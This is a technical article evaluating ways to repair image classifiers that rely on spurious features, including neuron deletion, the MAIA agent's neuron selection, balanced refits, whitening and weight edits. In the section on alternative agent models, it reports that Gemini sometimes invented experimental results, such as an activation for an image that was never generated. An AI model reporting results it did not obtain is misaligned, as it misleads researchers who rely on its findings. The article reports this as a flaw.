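IRM's lead of almost 12 points disappeared when the researchers chose the settings using images like the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing settings on images like the test images "oracle" selection, and want researchers to declare any use of it. They also argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings, which for neuron deletion include the number of neurons to delete.

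However, a validation set with the same spurious correlation as the training set is a poor basis for deciding when to stop deleting neurons. In MILAN's experiment, the validation images contain no misleading names, so validation accuracy reflects the harm a deletion does but not most of its benefit. A deletion that makes the network worse at reading may well lower validation accuracy, since reading the name gives the right answer on half of those images. The stopping rule will then tend to end the deletions too early, which is consistent with the choice of 8 neurons instead of 13.

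Such a choice went badly for Delzer and Bender, who had to pick the layer at which to remove one direction from a ResNet-18's activations. For a classifier of blond hair that relied on gender, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1 but test accuracy was highest at layer 6, so they ended up with a worse network than layer 6 would have given. They had averaged accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, but the validation set had only two images of the rarest combination. Getting one of these right or wrong changed the average by 12.5 points.

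An auditor who has found a text neuron can do better than either rule because they know what the spurious feature is. They can write random class names on some of the validation images and stop deleting neurons when accuracy on those images is highest, saving the real conflict set for the final test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a similar compromise, a validation set in which the spurious correlation is weaker than in training but stronger than in the test. The final test images should differ from the auditor's own, for instance in the position and style of the lettering. Otherwise, the test might not reveal that the edit only works for names in one typeface in one corner.

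### Controls for an edit

The experiment suggests four controls that any edit of this kind needs.

| Control | What it checks | Did the experiment have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an equal number of random neurons | Whether deleting any neurons would have the same effect | No |
| The same ranking without labels | Whether the labels add anything to the ranking | Yes, with a gain of under 1 point |
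| Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Whether the edit damages normal performance | In part |
| A stopping rule that never sees the test set | What the edit would gain in practice | Yes, with a gain of 3.1 points |

Random deletions are still needed alongside the ranking without labels, because that ranking selects neurons the network can easily spare, while random deletions show the effect of choosing neurons blindly. As with the satellite-image classifier, the random neurons should be about as active as the ones chosen by label and come from the same layers. Nineteen random sets would be enough for a simple test, since the edit would beat all nineteen only one time in twenty if the labels were worthless. Each set takes only one run over the test images.

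Hernandez and colleagues did use random deletions in another experiment, on a ResNet18 trained on all of ImageNet. They deleted 2% of its neurons at a time in an order based on the wording of the labels, and compared the results with five random orders, which show how much accuracy falls when neurons are deleted regardless of their labels. Accuracy fell faster than with random deletion when they deleted neurons whose labels had many adjectives. It fell more slowly when they deleted neurons whose labels combined very different words, such as the neuron for dog faces and cupcakes.

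Accuracy on the conflict set can rise because the network relies less on the writing or because it has become better at recognising objects in general. Comparing it with accuracy on clean images separates these explanations. The difference between the two accuracies was 11.1 points before the edit. The 44% figure is correct only if clean accuracy was still 69.9% after 13 deletions, which would leave a difference of 6.2 points. If clean accuracy had fallen to 67.9%, the difference would be only 4.2 points, but the network would have lost some of its ability to recognise objects. If it had risen to 72%, the difference would be 8.3 points, and much of the gain would be unrelated to text.

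The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because the researchers tracked validation accuracy during the deletions on a set that mixes clean images with correctly named ones. The two groups need separate figures. A successful edit should leave accuracy unchanged on clean images but lower it somewhat on correctly named ones, since the network loses a clue that happened to be right. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports this second figure, accuracy on images where the spurious feature agrees with the class, next to worst-group accuracy, to check that a correction does not needlessly spoil predictions that were already right.

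### A planted, visible and known feature

Because the researchers had planted the names themselves, they knew what caused the drop in accuracy, which is rare in audits of real classifiers. This also made the neurons much easier to find, since the researchers knew what to look for before reading any labels and needed only three words to describe it. The writing had sharp edges, was always in the same corner and appeared in half of the training images. MILAN was trained on human descriptions that mention text, so it could describe neurons that respond to writing.

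Few of these advantages remain when nobody suspects the feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also planted spurious features in training images, but assumed that the person looking for them did not know what they were. They tested three kinds of explanation: methods that highlight important parts of the input, methods that test for a chosen concept, and methods that rank the most influential training images. All three were ineffective when the feature was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background.

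Adebayo and colleagues did not test neuron labels, which do not require the auditor to name the feature in advance. But a blurred background would be hard for MILAN to label too. The exemplars of a neuron that responds to blurred backgrounds would show 15 different scenes, and a captioning model could easily describe whatever objects they had in common instead of the blur.

The methods that highlight parts of the input also sometimes indicated a spurious feature in networks that did not rely on one. A stricter version of the text experiment would guard against both problems. One group of researchers would train two networks, one with a planted feature and one without, and give the neuron labels from both to auditors who did not know which was which. The auditors would have to name the feature, choose which neurons to delete and decide when to stop before anyone looked at the conflict set.

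## Selecting reliable neurons and refitting the final layer

An auditor can fit a new final layer using only the neurons that respond to the object, instead of deleting suspect neurons. Refitting has an advantage over deletion, which leaves the remaining weights at values that suited the full set of neurons. In the invented bird classifier, the waterbird score minus the landbird score was 2 × webbed feet + 3 × open water − 3 × trees. Deleting the two background neurons leaves 2 × webbed feet, so if activations are never negative, no picture can score higher for landbird than for waterbird. A refit might produce 4 × webbed feet − 2, which is 2 for a gull and −2 for a woodpecker.

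If S is the set of neurons to keep, the final layer calculates the class scores as before, but only from the neurons in S. The refit looks for the weights and constants that minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i), where p(c | x) = exp(score(c)) / Σ_d exp(score(d))

Here y_i is the correct class of image x_i, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. This is ordinary logistic regression on the activations, and it is quick because the rest of the network stays fixed. The fit can even use images that contain the spurious correlation, provided that the neurons in S carry little information about the spurious feature, and choosing such a set is the difficult part.

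### An agent that experiments on neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called MAIA that automates this choice. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images as well as text. GPT-4V writes short Python programs to run on the network, then receives the results.

1. Fetch the neuron's exemplar set of 15 masked images.
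2. Write a list of hypotheses about what the neuron responds to.
3. Make new pictures to test them. Stable Diffusion draws pictures from text prompts, and an image editor, InstructPix2Pix, changes one thing in a picture.
4. Measure the neuron's activation on each picture.
5. Revise the hypotheses and repeat, then write a description and a short label.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one of these sessions. The neuron's exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks, so MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes. It then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rose. A method that only captions exemplars, such as MILAN, could not have tested which of the three mattered.

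The experiments seem to improve the descriptions. In one test, people read a description of a neuron and had to pick which of four sets of images activated it strongly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Network | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's descriptions | Experts' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (image part) | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO, a vision transformer | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

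The experts were eight interpretability researchers who used the same tools as MAIA. They needed a median of seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the difficult ones.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Some respond to one object only when another is present, such as a dog only when there is a leash. An auditor particularly needs to recognise these conditional neurons, because their exemplars all show the object and a label like "dog" would make them look harmless. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, but this figure covers all the artificial neurons together, so MAIA could still be weak on the conditional ones.

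### Sorting dog neurons

For the repair experiment, the researchers used Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. Each breed appears mainly with one kind of background in the training images, and the pairings change in the test images. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for one pass through 22,810 images and held out another 2,534 for validation, with the same correlation between breed and background. In this network, 512 neurons feed the final layer.

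Running an agent on all 512 would have been slow, so they first reduced the number to 50. They fitted a new final layer on the validation images with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds

λ Σ |w_cj|

to the quantity that the fit minimises. The penalty grows at the same rate λ however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless it reduces the error faster than that. Raising λ sets more weights to zero, and the researchers adjusted it until 50 neurons had non-zero weights. These are the neurons that best predict the breed when each breed has its usual background, so they can include many background neurons.

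MAIA then examined each of the 50 neurons separately. The researchers told it to label a neuron selective only if it responded to a single breed in every setting, and to label it spurious otherwise or when in doubt. This definition of "spurious" is broader than usual because it includes any neuron that responds to several breeds.

MAIA often tested all four breeds in several environments, and if every exemplar had the same background, it checked whether the background mattered. The following example uses invented activations to show how these tests distinguish three neurons, each with an exemplar set of 15 corgis on beaches.

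| Generated picture | Corgi neuron | Beach neuron | Corgi-on-beach neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi on a beach | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Corgi in snow | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Corgi in a jungle | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Labrador on a beach | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Labrador in snow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | selective | spurious | spurious |

The exemplars alone help little because nearly all the corgis in the validation set are on beaches. Masks would probably expose the beach neuron, but not the corgi-on-beach neuron if its strongest activations were on the dog. Finding that neuron requires testing it on images of corgis in other places.

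The strict criterion can exclude neurons that detect core features. A neuron for short legs would respond to both corgis and dachshunds, so MAIA should discard it, even though short legs help to rule out labradors. MAIA kept 22 neurons and rejected 28, but the 28 are not necessarily all background neurons.

### Where the gain comes from

The researchers refitted the final layer on the 22 neurons, still using the unbalanced validation images, and compared the result with several alternatives. In the table, "balanced" means that the background no longer predicts the breed.

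| Neurons in the final layer | Number | Images for selection and refit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | – | 73.1% |
| All 50 preselected by ℓ1 | 50 | Unbalanced | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | Unbalanced | 70.5% (± 5) |
| Top 22 by ℓ1 | 22 | Unbalanced | 75.7% |
| MILAN's labels | 23 | Unbalanced | 78.6% |
| GPT-4V's labels for the same exemplars | 23 | Unbalanced | 69.0% |
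| MAIA's choice | 22 | Unbalanced | **83.7%** |
| Chosen by ℓ1 from all 512 | 147 | Balanced | 83.0% |
| Top 22 by ℓ1 from all 512 | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

The whole procedure raised accuracy by 10.6 points and removed 39% of the errors. The first 4.8 points came from reducing the 512 neurons to 50 and refitting on the validation images, before MAIA was used. The other 5.8 points came with the reduction from 50 neurons to the 22 MAIA selected.

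Using fewer neurons does not explain those 5.8 points, since random sets of 22 of the 50 neurons did worse on average than all 50. These random sets are the best control for MAIA's selection because they come from the same 50 neurons, are the same size and went through the same kind of refit. MAIA's selection beat their average by 13.2 points. If the "± 5" is a standard deviation and the accuracies are roughly normal, about one random set in 240 would do as well.

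The comparison with all 50 neurons is harder to interpret. The researchers tested the 50, and the top 22 by ℓ1, using the fit with its ℓ1 penalty still in place, but they refitted MAIA's neurons without any penalty. Part of the 5.8 points could therefore come from dropping the penalty. An unpenalised refit on all 50 neurons would show whether it does.

MILAN isn't designed to judge whether a neuron is selective, so the researchers picked by hand every neuron whose label described dogs rather than their surroundings. This gave 78.6%, which about one random set in 19 would reach. GPT-4V's labels for the same exemplars gave 69.0%, slightly below the average random set. GPT-4V did much better as an agent than as a captioner, which is some evidence that the experiments helped, and not just the stronger model.

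But the two uses of GPT-4V differed in the selection rule as well as the experiments. As a captioner, it only labeled neurons, and the researchers kept those with dog-related labels. As an agent, it had to apply a much stricter rule, selecting neurons that respond to one breed in every setting. A neuron labeled "dog on grass" might pass the looser rule but might respond to any breed. To separate the effect of the stricter rule from that of the experiments, one could give GPT-4V the strict rule and the exemplars but no way to make new pictures.

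Repeating the selection would also help. The 5.1-point gap between MAIA and MILAN is about as large as the typical deviation of one random set from the average, and each method made only one selection. A second run of MAIA might keep somewhat different neurons and score a few points higher or lower.

### What MAIA had to work with

Rott Shaham and colleagues stress that MAIA had no access to balanced images, but it could use an image generator to make pictures such as a corgi in snow. Its instructions listed the dataset's four breeds and five environments (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow), though not which breed went with which environment. Someone with this information could generate a few hundred pictures covering every combination and use them to refit the final layer directly, which is the most obvious missing comparison. In the experiment, sets of only 320 balanced images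 were enough to match or beat MAIA. Those images came from the dataset itself, so generated ones might work less well.

Spawrious also suits the tools unusually well. Its creators made the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA makes its test pictures with version 1.5, so the test pictures are much like the network's training images. If the network had been trained on real photographs, a low activation might mean that the neuron doesn't respond to corgis in snow, or only that the generated corgi looks artificial.

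The researchers also used only four classes and the variant of the dataset that its creators call easy. The backgrounds fill most of the picture and are simple to name, unlike a slight blur or a faint watermark. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, 50 neurons would hardly be enough, and the agent would have to check far more classes and settings for each neuron.

Even on simple requests, the image editor sometimes leaves an object in place, removes the wrong one or changes most of the picture, and the generator may draw a flag when prompted for a flagpole without one. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore told MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, instead of removals, which reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator, improved MAIA's descriptions, which suggests that the tools were limiting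 its performance.

The researchers also warn of confirmation bias. In one session, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any exemplar, then wrote an overly specific description based on that picture alone, without further tests. MAIA can limit this bias by using a new instance of GPT-4V, which has not seen the hypotheses, to describe the pictures. MIT CSAIL also lists premature conclusions from minimal evidence as a weakness.

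The researchers told MAIA to update its hypotheses only if a picture produced a higher activation than earlier ones, which may have made this worse. That rule makes sense for finding what activates a neuron most, but it is less suited to finding a spurious neuron, where the informative result is a low activation, such as when a supposed corgi neuron stays inactive for a corgi in snow.

### Other models as the agent

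GPT-4V is now an old model, and much of the trouble with early agents was in basic skills. Rott Shaham and colleagues also tried the open model LLaVA-NeXT and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as alternatives. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses, and both copied example code from the instructions. They also sometimes invented results. For example, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that nobody had generated.

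The crowd-worker study *Beyond Top Activations* later ran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper OpenAI model. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 neurons in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer, so the researchers had to run MAIA on those neurons again. Three open models, including an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, did not work well as the agent. They failed to write working code, lost track of the images in long prompts and could take only one image at a time.

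These runs tested whether the agent could describe neurons, not whether it could choose 22 dog neurons for a refit, so they provide little evidence about how much of the 10.6-point gain another agent would achieve. A current model should make fewer coding errors, but it would have the same problem if the image editor failed to change the background.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, an agent that builds on MAIA's tools but can reuse variables from earlier experiments and works with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That should make it easier to compare a new picture with all the earlier ones instead of only the last few.

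Selecting features before labelling them still makes sense because fewer then need labels. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start from a large pool of sparse-autoencoder features and choose a few dozen that together reproduce an existing classifier's predictions. In each round, they look for images on which the chosen features predict the classifier's output badly, then add the feature that best explains the remaining error. They name the features only after choosing them all. They argue that running an agent's experiments is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands, and that a person can still check the shorter list.

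This kind of preselection does not remove spurious features, and may well favour them. If the existing classifier uses beaches to recognise corgis, a beach feature will help reproduce its predictions. Stammer and colleagues point out that even a well-named feature may help the classifier for the wrong reason, so someone who knows the subject has to review the names. The ℓ1 step in the Spawrious experiment has the same weakness, which is why the experiment needed MAIA's second selection.

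### Refitting on balanced images

If balanced images are available, the auditor can skip the neuron labels. Kirichenko and colleagues had a bird classifier that had learned good bird features but weighted the background too heavily. They proposed refitting the final layer on a set of images in which every group is equally common. Holstege and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to take a validation set with group labels, keep the same number of images from each group, and fit a new final layer on those.

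Refitting on a balanced set works because the background no longer helps distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the original bird images, a water neuron reduces the error on most waterbirds, so the fit gives it a large weight. In a balanced set, half the waterbirds are on land and half the landbirds are on water. A large weight on the water neuron then causes as many errors as it prevents, and using the bird features gives a lower error.

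The rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so an auditor balancing it could keep 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795. Such a small set is enough only because the refit leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to know the spurious feature and label it in every image. MAIA's neuron selection avoids this requirement, although its instructions did name the possible backgrounds.

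On Spawrious, refitting with 320 balanced images gave 83.0% accuracy when the fit could use any of the 512 neurons, and 86.5% when the penalty limited it to 22. Both figures are averages over ten balanced sets. The 83.0% may understate the method's potential accuracy, because Kirichenko and colleagues combine fits on several balanced samples, whereas Rott Shaham and colleagues allowed only one sample per fit.

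The 22 neurons chosen with balanced data beat MAIA's 22 by 2.8 points in accuracy. This gap reflects both the choice of neurons and their weights, since the balanced images improved both. Some of MAIA's neurons may still carry background information, and refitting on unbalanced images could make the classifier rely on it. Refitting MAIA's 22 neurons on balanced images would show how much of the gap comes from the weights and how much from the selection.

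### Whitening the activations

Holstege and colleagues propose a repair that needs neither neuron labels nor balanced images. Whitening removes the advantage that standard fitting gives to high-variance features, such as backgrounds, by transforming the activations so that all directions vary equally. If x is the list of activations for an image, the whitened list is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − mean of x)

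The columns of U are directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and Λ contains the variance along each. The transformation rotates the activations onto these directions and divides each resulting coordinate by its standard deviation.

The effect is easiest to see in the usual penalty on large weights, the sum of their squares. Let v_k be the weight on whitened direction k, and λ_k the original variance along it. Without whitening, the penalty on the same classifier is

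Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

A direction with large variance needs only small weights to affect the score, so its weight penalty is small. Standardisation, which scales each neuron separately to variance 1, does not solve this. Suppose 100 neurons respond to water and rise and fall exactly together, while 4 neurons do the same for webbed feet. After standardisation, the shared water direction has a variance of 100 and the webbed-feet direction a variance of 4. The penalty for the same contribution to the score is then 25 times smaller if it comes from the water. After whitening, the penalty is the same for both.

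Holstege and colleagues consider a theoretical case with a core feature that always indicates the right class, a spurious feature that agrees with it 90% of the time but has five times the scale, and many noise features. With the amount of noise in their simulations, their formula implies that the core feature contributes about 46 times as much as the spurious one in a whitened classifier. Real core features are less dependable, since a bird may be half hidden or face away from the camera.

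On Waterbirds, with a ResNet-50, whitening the activations before the refit raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 13.5 points over ten training runs compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation. Standardisation therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing. Whitening also improved the average accuracy over the four groups, so any losses on the common groups were smaller than the gains on the others. On a language task in which negation words were the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it anyway.

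That result points to the method's main limit, which is that whitening reduces the advantage of high-variance features whether or not they are spurious. If a watermark causes little variation in the activations, whitening could even make it easier for the final layer to use. Whitening also inflates directions with tiny variances, which may be mostly noise, so Holstege and colleagues estimate the variances with a correction that keeps the smallest ones from being too small.

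Rott Shaham and colleagues standardised the activations in all their fits. Standardising was the worst of the three options on Waterbirds, so their ℓ1 comparisons may be weaker than they could have been. The choice probably matters much less for MAIA's own refit. If the 22 neurons do not separate the four breeds perfectly, the weights in a fit without a penalty adjust to cancel any such rescaling, so the predictions stay the same.

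Whitening is hard to combine with neuron labels because each whitened direction is a mixture of neurons. If an auditor whitened the activations first and then selected directions with an ℓ1 penalty, no label would describe the selected directions. An auditor who wants to use both whitening and labels should select neurons first, then whiten only the activations of the selected neurons.

Another method, NeuronTune, selects neurons without naming them. According to Holstege and colleagues, it finds neurons with high activations on validation images that the classifier gets wrong, removes those neurons and refits the final layer. In the bird classifier, many of those images would be waterbirds on land, which activate the tree neurons. NeuronTune would have been a good comparison for MAIA because it needs no group labels or agent, though it does need enough misclassified validation images to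 learn from.

| Approach | What the auditor needs | Result | Dataset and measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA's neurons, refit | Unbalanced images, agent, image generator | 73.1% to 83.7% | Spawrious, test accuracy |
| Refit on balanced images | A few hundred balanced images | 83.0%, or 86.5% with 22 neurons | Spawrious, test accuracy |
| Whitening, refit | Unbalanced images | Up 13.5 points | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |

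Whitening's gain of 13.5 points doesn't show that it is better than MAIA, which gained 10.6, because the datasets, networks and measures all differ. Worst-group accuracy can also rise a lot when only one small group improves. Whitening's gain is relative to a refit without preprocessing, while MAIA's is relative to the original network. A fair test would run whitening and NeuronTune on the Spawrious network that MAIA used, which would take little computation because both methods change only the final layer. If either matched MAIA's 83.7%, MAIA's main advantage would be that it gives the auditor a list of neurons and reasons for rejecting them.

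## Why a classifier may keep the dependence after neurons are deleted

An edit can raise a classifier's accuracy without removing most of its dependence on a spurious feature. Dreyer and colleagues found this when they used SemanticLens to repair a skin-cancer classifier.

### Forty deleted neurons in a skin-cancer classifier

The classifier, a VGG-16, sorts close-up photographs of skin into "melanoma", a dangerous cancer, and "other". Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). The researchers wrote phrases for each of these signs, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and roughly two dozen more for things that should not affect the diagnosis, including rulers, plasters, hair, ink marks and reddened skin.

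SemanticLens matched the neurons to these phrases. According to the relevance scores, neurons for reddened skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to "other", while a neuron for measuring scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The photographs also have this bias, since none of the melanoma images in the test set shows a plaster or reddened skin.

Dreyer and colleagues compared two repairs. In the first, they deleted the neurons with spurious labels, 40 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer, without any retraining. In the second, they retrained the network on altered data. They removed training images that contained the artefacts, which they found by looking at the images that strongly activated the labelled neurons. They also pasted handmade artefacts onto random images during training to weaken the link between artefacts and the diagnosis.

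Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The researchers give these figures for the two repairs together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from deletion. We also can't infer much from accuracy on these images about how the classifier behaves when an artefact is present.

To measure that, they added artefacts to clean test images. For plasters and rulers, they took a photograph A with the artefact and a soft mask M, close to 1 on the artefact and 0 elsewhere, and blended it into the clean image D:

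new image = (1 − M) · D + M · A

For reddened skin, they laid a uniform pink over the whole picture at 30% strength:

new pixel = 0.7 · old pixel + 0.3 · (231, 128, 151)

The three numbers are amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, taken from test photographs of reddened skin.

Deleting the 40 neurons only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to these artefacts. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by over 20%. Retraining strongly reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts.

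### What the red tint changes

This fall is surprising because the red-skin neurons push predictions towards "other", so a red tint should help the network classify non-melanoma images correctly. Instead, the tint pushed many of them towards "melanoma", so it must have affected other neurons as well.

A likely reason is that the tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it. The phrases for melanoma colours include "red and blue color" and "red and black color", so a harmless dark mole under a red tint might activate neurons for real warning signs. The formula also shrinks the difference between any two pixels by 30%, which makes the edge of the lesion fainter. Part of the fall may therefore not be due to a dependence on reddened skin.

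As controls, the auditor could apply a green or blue tint of the same strength, or redden only the skin outside the lesion. If a green tint harmed performance as much as a red one, the problem would be a general sensitivity to colour and contrast. The retrained network may also have had an advantage if the handmade artefacts included a similar tint, because it would then have been trained on images very close to those in the test.

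The plaster and ruler tests change less of the picture than the tint does, and deletion made little difference there either, so the tint's odd behaviour can't explain the whole failure. Deletion did have some effect on real photographs. Dreyer and colleagues report that class scores for images with plasters or reddened skin became less extreme, which they interpret as weaker reliance on these features.

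### Neurons that the labels missed

If the 512 neurons feed the class scores directly, an auditor can calculate which of them carry the remaining dependence. Let x be a clean image, x′ the same image with the artefact, and u_j the weight of neuron j towards "melanoma" minus its weight towards "other". The artefact then changes the lead of "melanoma" by

Σ_j u_j · (a_j(x′) − a_j(x))

Each term is one neuron's share of the change, and the shares add up exactly to the whole change. If a few neurons outside the deleted group have large shares, the label search missed them. If hundreds of neurons have small shares, a label search is unlikely to find them all.

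The second case can leave more of the dependence in place than one might expect. Suppose that a plaster changes the lead by 0.05 through each of the 40 deleted neurons and by 0.01 through each of the other 472, always in the same direction. The deleted neurons are five times as sensitive, but together they account for only 2.0 of the total change of 6.7, so deleting them removes about 30% of the effect. The other neurons would probably have sensible labels that do not mention plasters, because a weak response to plasters would hardly influence which images activate them most.

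Dreyer and colleagues do not report these shares for the skin-cancer classifier, but other experiments of theirs show how common overlapping neurons are. In an ImageNet ResNet50, they found over a hundred neurons related to dogs. They measure the overlap in a layer of m neurons by finding, for each neuron, the other neuron with the most similar exemplars in the vector space of CLIP or a similar model, and averaging these similarities:

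redundancy = (1/m) Σ_k max over j ≠ k of cos(v_k, v_j)

By this measure, larger networks such as ResNet101 have more redundancy, as does a VGG-13 trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Dropout penalises dependence on any single neuron, so it encourages backups, which make a later deletion ineffective. But dropout had little effect on two ResNets.

The measure compares how exemplars look, but neurons with similar exemplars may still have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and a striped boarfish, which look alike but are evidence for different classes when a classifier has to tell the two animals apart. A high score is therefore a reason to look for backup neurons, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

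Labelling errors could also have left some strongly responding neurons in place. VGG networks seem harder to label than ResNets. When the researchers used more exemplars per neuron, labels for ResNets improved up to about 20 exemplars, while labels for VGG networks stayed about the same or got worse. They suspect that the exemplars for many VGG neurons share no clear theme, so adding more only adds noise.

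The researchers trained the skin-cancer classifier with a penalty on neuron activations, which made neurons more specific and less redundant in their ImageNet experiments. Deletion might therefore work even less well on a network trained without this penalty.

### Neurons that respond to both the lesion and the patch

Some neurons respond to both core and spurious features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such neurons after refitting the final layer of a ResNet50 on balanced images. One of their datasets contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do, so the researchers created the missing group by adding patches to malignant images, 60 for the refit and 479 for the test.

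| Group | Accuracy before refit | Accuracy after refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The refit set 96% of the weights to zero, leaving about 80 of the 2,048 neurons. Le and colleagues examined heatmaps of individual neurons and described three kinds. Some neurons respond to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the image border, and the refit gave these a weight of zero. Others respond only to the lesion, and the refit kept them. But it also kept neurons that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one.

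The evidence for these mixed neurons is a few example images. Le and colleagues do not count the mixed neurons or ablate them, and they warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. The accuracies support their conclusion that patches still matter. After the refit, accuracy is 18 points higher on benign images with a patch than on those without one, and 13 points higher on malignant images with a patch.

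If a patch still pushed predictions towards "benign", it would lower accuracy on malignant images, so a simple dependence on patches would not produce this pattern. One explanation is that every malignant image with a patch, in both the refit and the test, had the patch added artificially. The new final layer could have learned to associate real patches with benign lesions and added patches with malignant ones, which would mean the repair introduced a new spurious feature. Testing the classifier on benign images with artificially added patches would show whether it did.

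Mixed neurons are a problem for deletion because a neuron with a purely spurious label may be compensating for one. Take an invented classifier with a mixed neuron m, which responds to the lesion and the patch, and a neuron p, which responds only to the patch:

m = lesion + patch
malignant score minus benign score = 2m − 5p = 2 × lesion − 3 × patch

An auditor would find p by its label and delete it. This leaves 2m, which equals 2 × lesion + 2 × patch. The classifier depends on the patch almost as much as before, but now a patch makes it more likely to predict cancer. To remove the dependence, the auditor would have to keep p and change its weight from −5 to −2.

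A refit on balanced images can find that weight if the mixed neuron adds the two responses, but not if the neuron switches from one to the other, as Le and colleagues describe. Once the neuron has switched to the patch, its activation no longer contains information about the lesion, and no weight can recover it. The classifier must then rely on other neurons that still respond to the lesion.

Software can flag some mixed neurons in advance. Dreyer and colleagues split a neuron's exemplars into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and calculate

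polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of cluster 1, sum of cluster 2)

The result is close to 0 if the clusters show similar things and close to 1 if they show unrelated things. In a study with crowd workers, the measure correlated fairly well with human judgements (above 0.74). But if patches activate a neuron more strongly than lesions do, all of its exemplars may show patches, and the neuron will look purely spurious. An auditor would also have to measure its activation on lesions without patches.

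### Changing a layer's weights with ten cleaned images

If many neurons carry a spurious feature, changing how a whole layer responds to it may work better than deleting neurons. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of images and without neuron labels.

1. Take a photograph with a coloured patch and make a cleaned copy by covering the patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.
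2. Run both versions through the network and estimate, for each layer, how much an edit there could reduce the difference between the two predictions.
3. Edit the layer with the highest estimate, so that it responds to the patched image as it does to the cleaned one.
4. Repeat until the predictions are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit.

Step 3 treats a layer as a table that turns an input list k into an output list Wk, where W contains the layer's weights. If k* is the input that comes from the patch, the edit changes the weights to

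W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ

where C summarises which inputs usually occur together and Λ is a list of numbers chosen to give the desired output for k*. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ times the single number k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k. This number is near zero for inputs that have little in common with the patch, so the layer treats them almost as before. The edit can alter the response of every neuron in the layer to the patch without deleting any of them.

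The researchers tested this on an EfficientNet-B4 convolutional network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Coloured patches appear only in benign images, as in the dataset of Le and colleagues. The gap in the last column is the accuracy that a patch adds.

| Edit | Cleaned images | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
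| Ordinary further training | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Ordinary further training | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Weight edit, last feature layer only | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Weight edit, layer chosen each time | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The full method almost closed the gap with ten cleaned images. Accuracy without patches stayed at about 61%, so the gap shrank because the method removed the benefit of the patch, not because the network got better at recognising benign lesions. A good edit should do this when the network has no better features to use. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests test sets of about 200 images, so the difference between gaps of 1.5 and 4.5 points may be only about six images.

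The table omits the most important case, in which a patch makes the network call a malignant lesion benign. The comparison covers patches only as they occur in the dataset, on benign skin. Adding patches to malignant images, as Le and colleagues did, would have tested this case.

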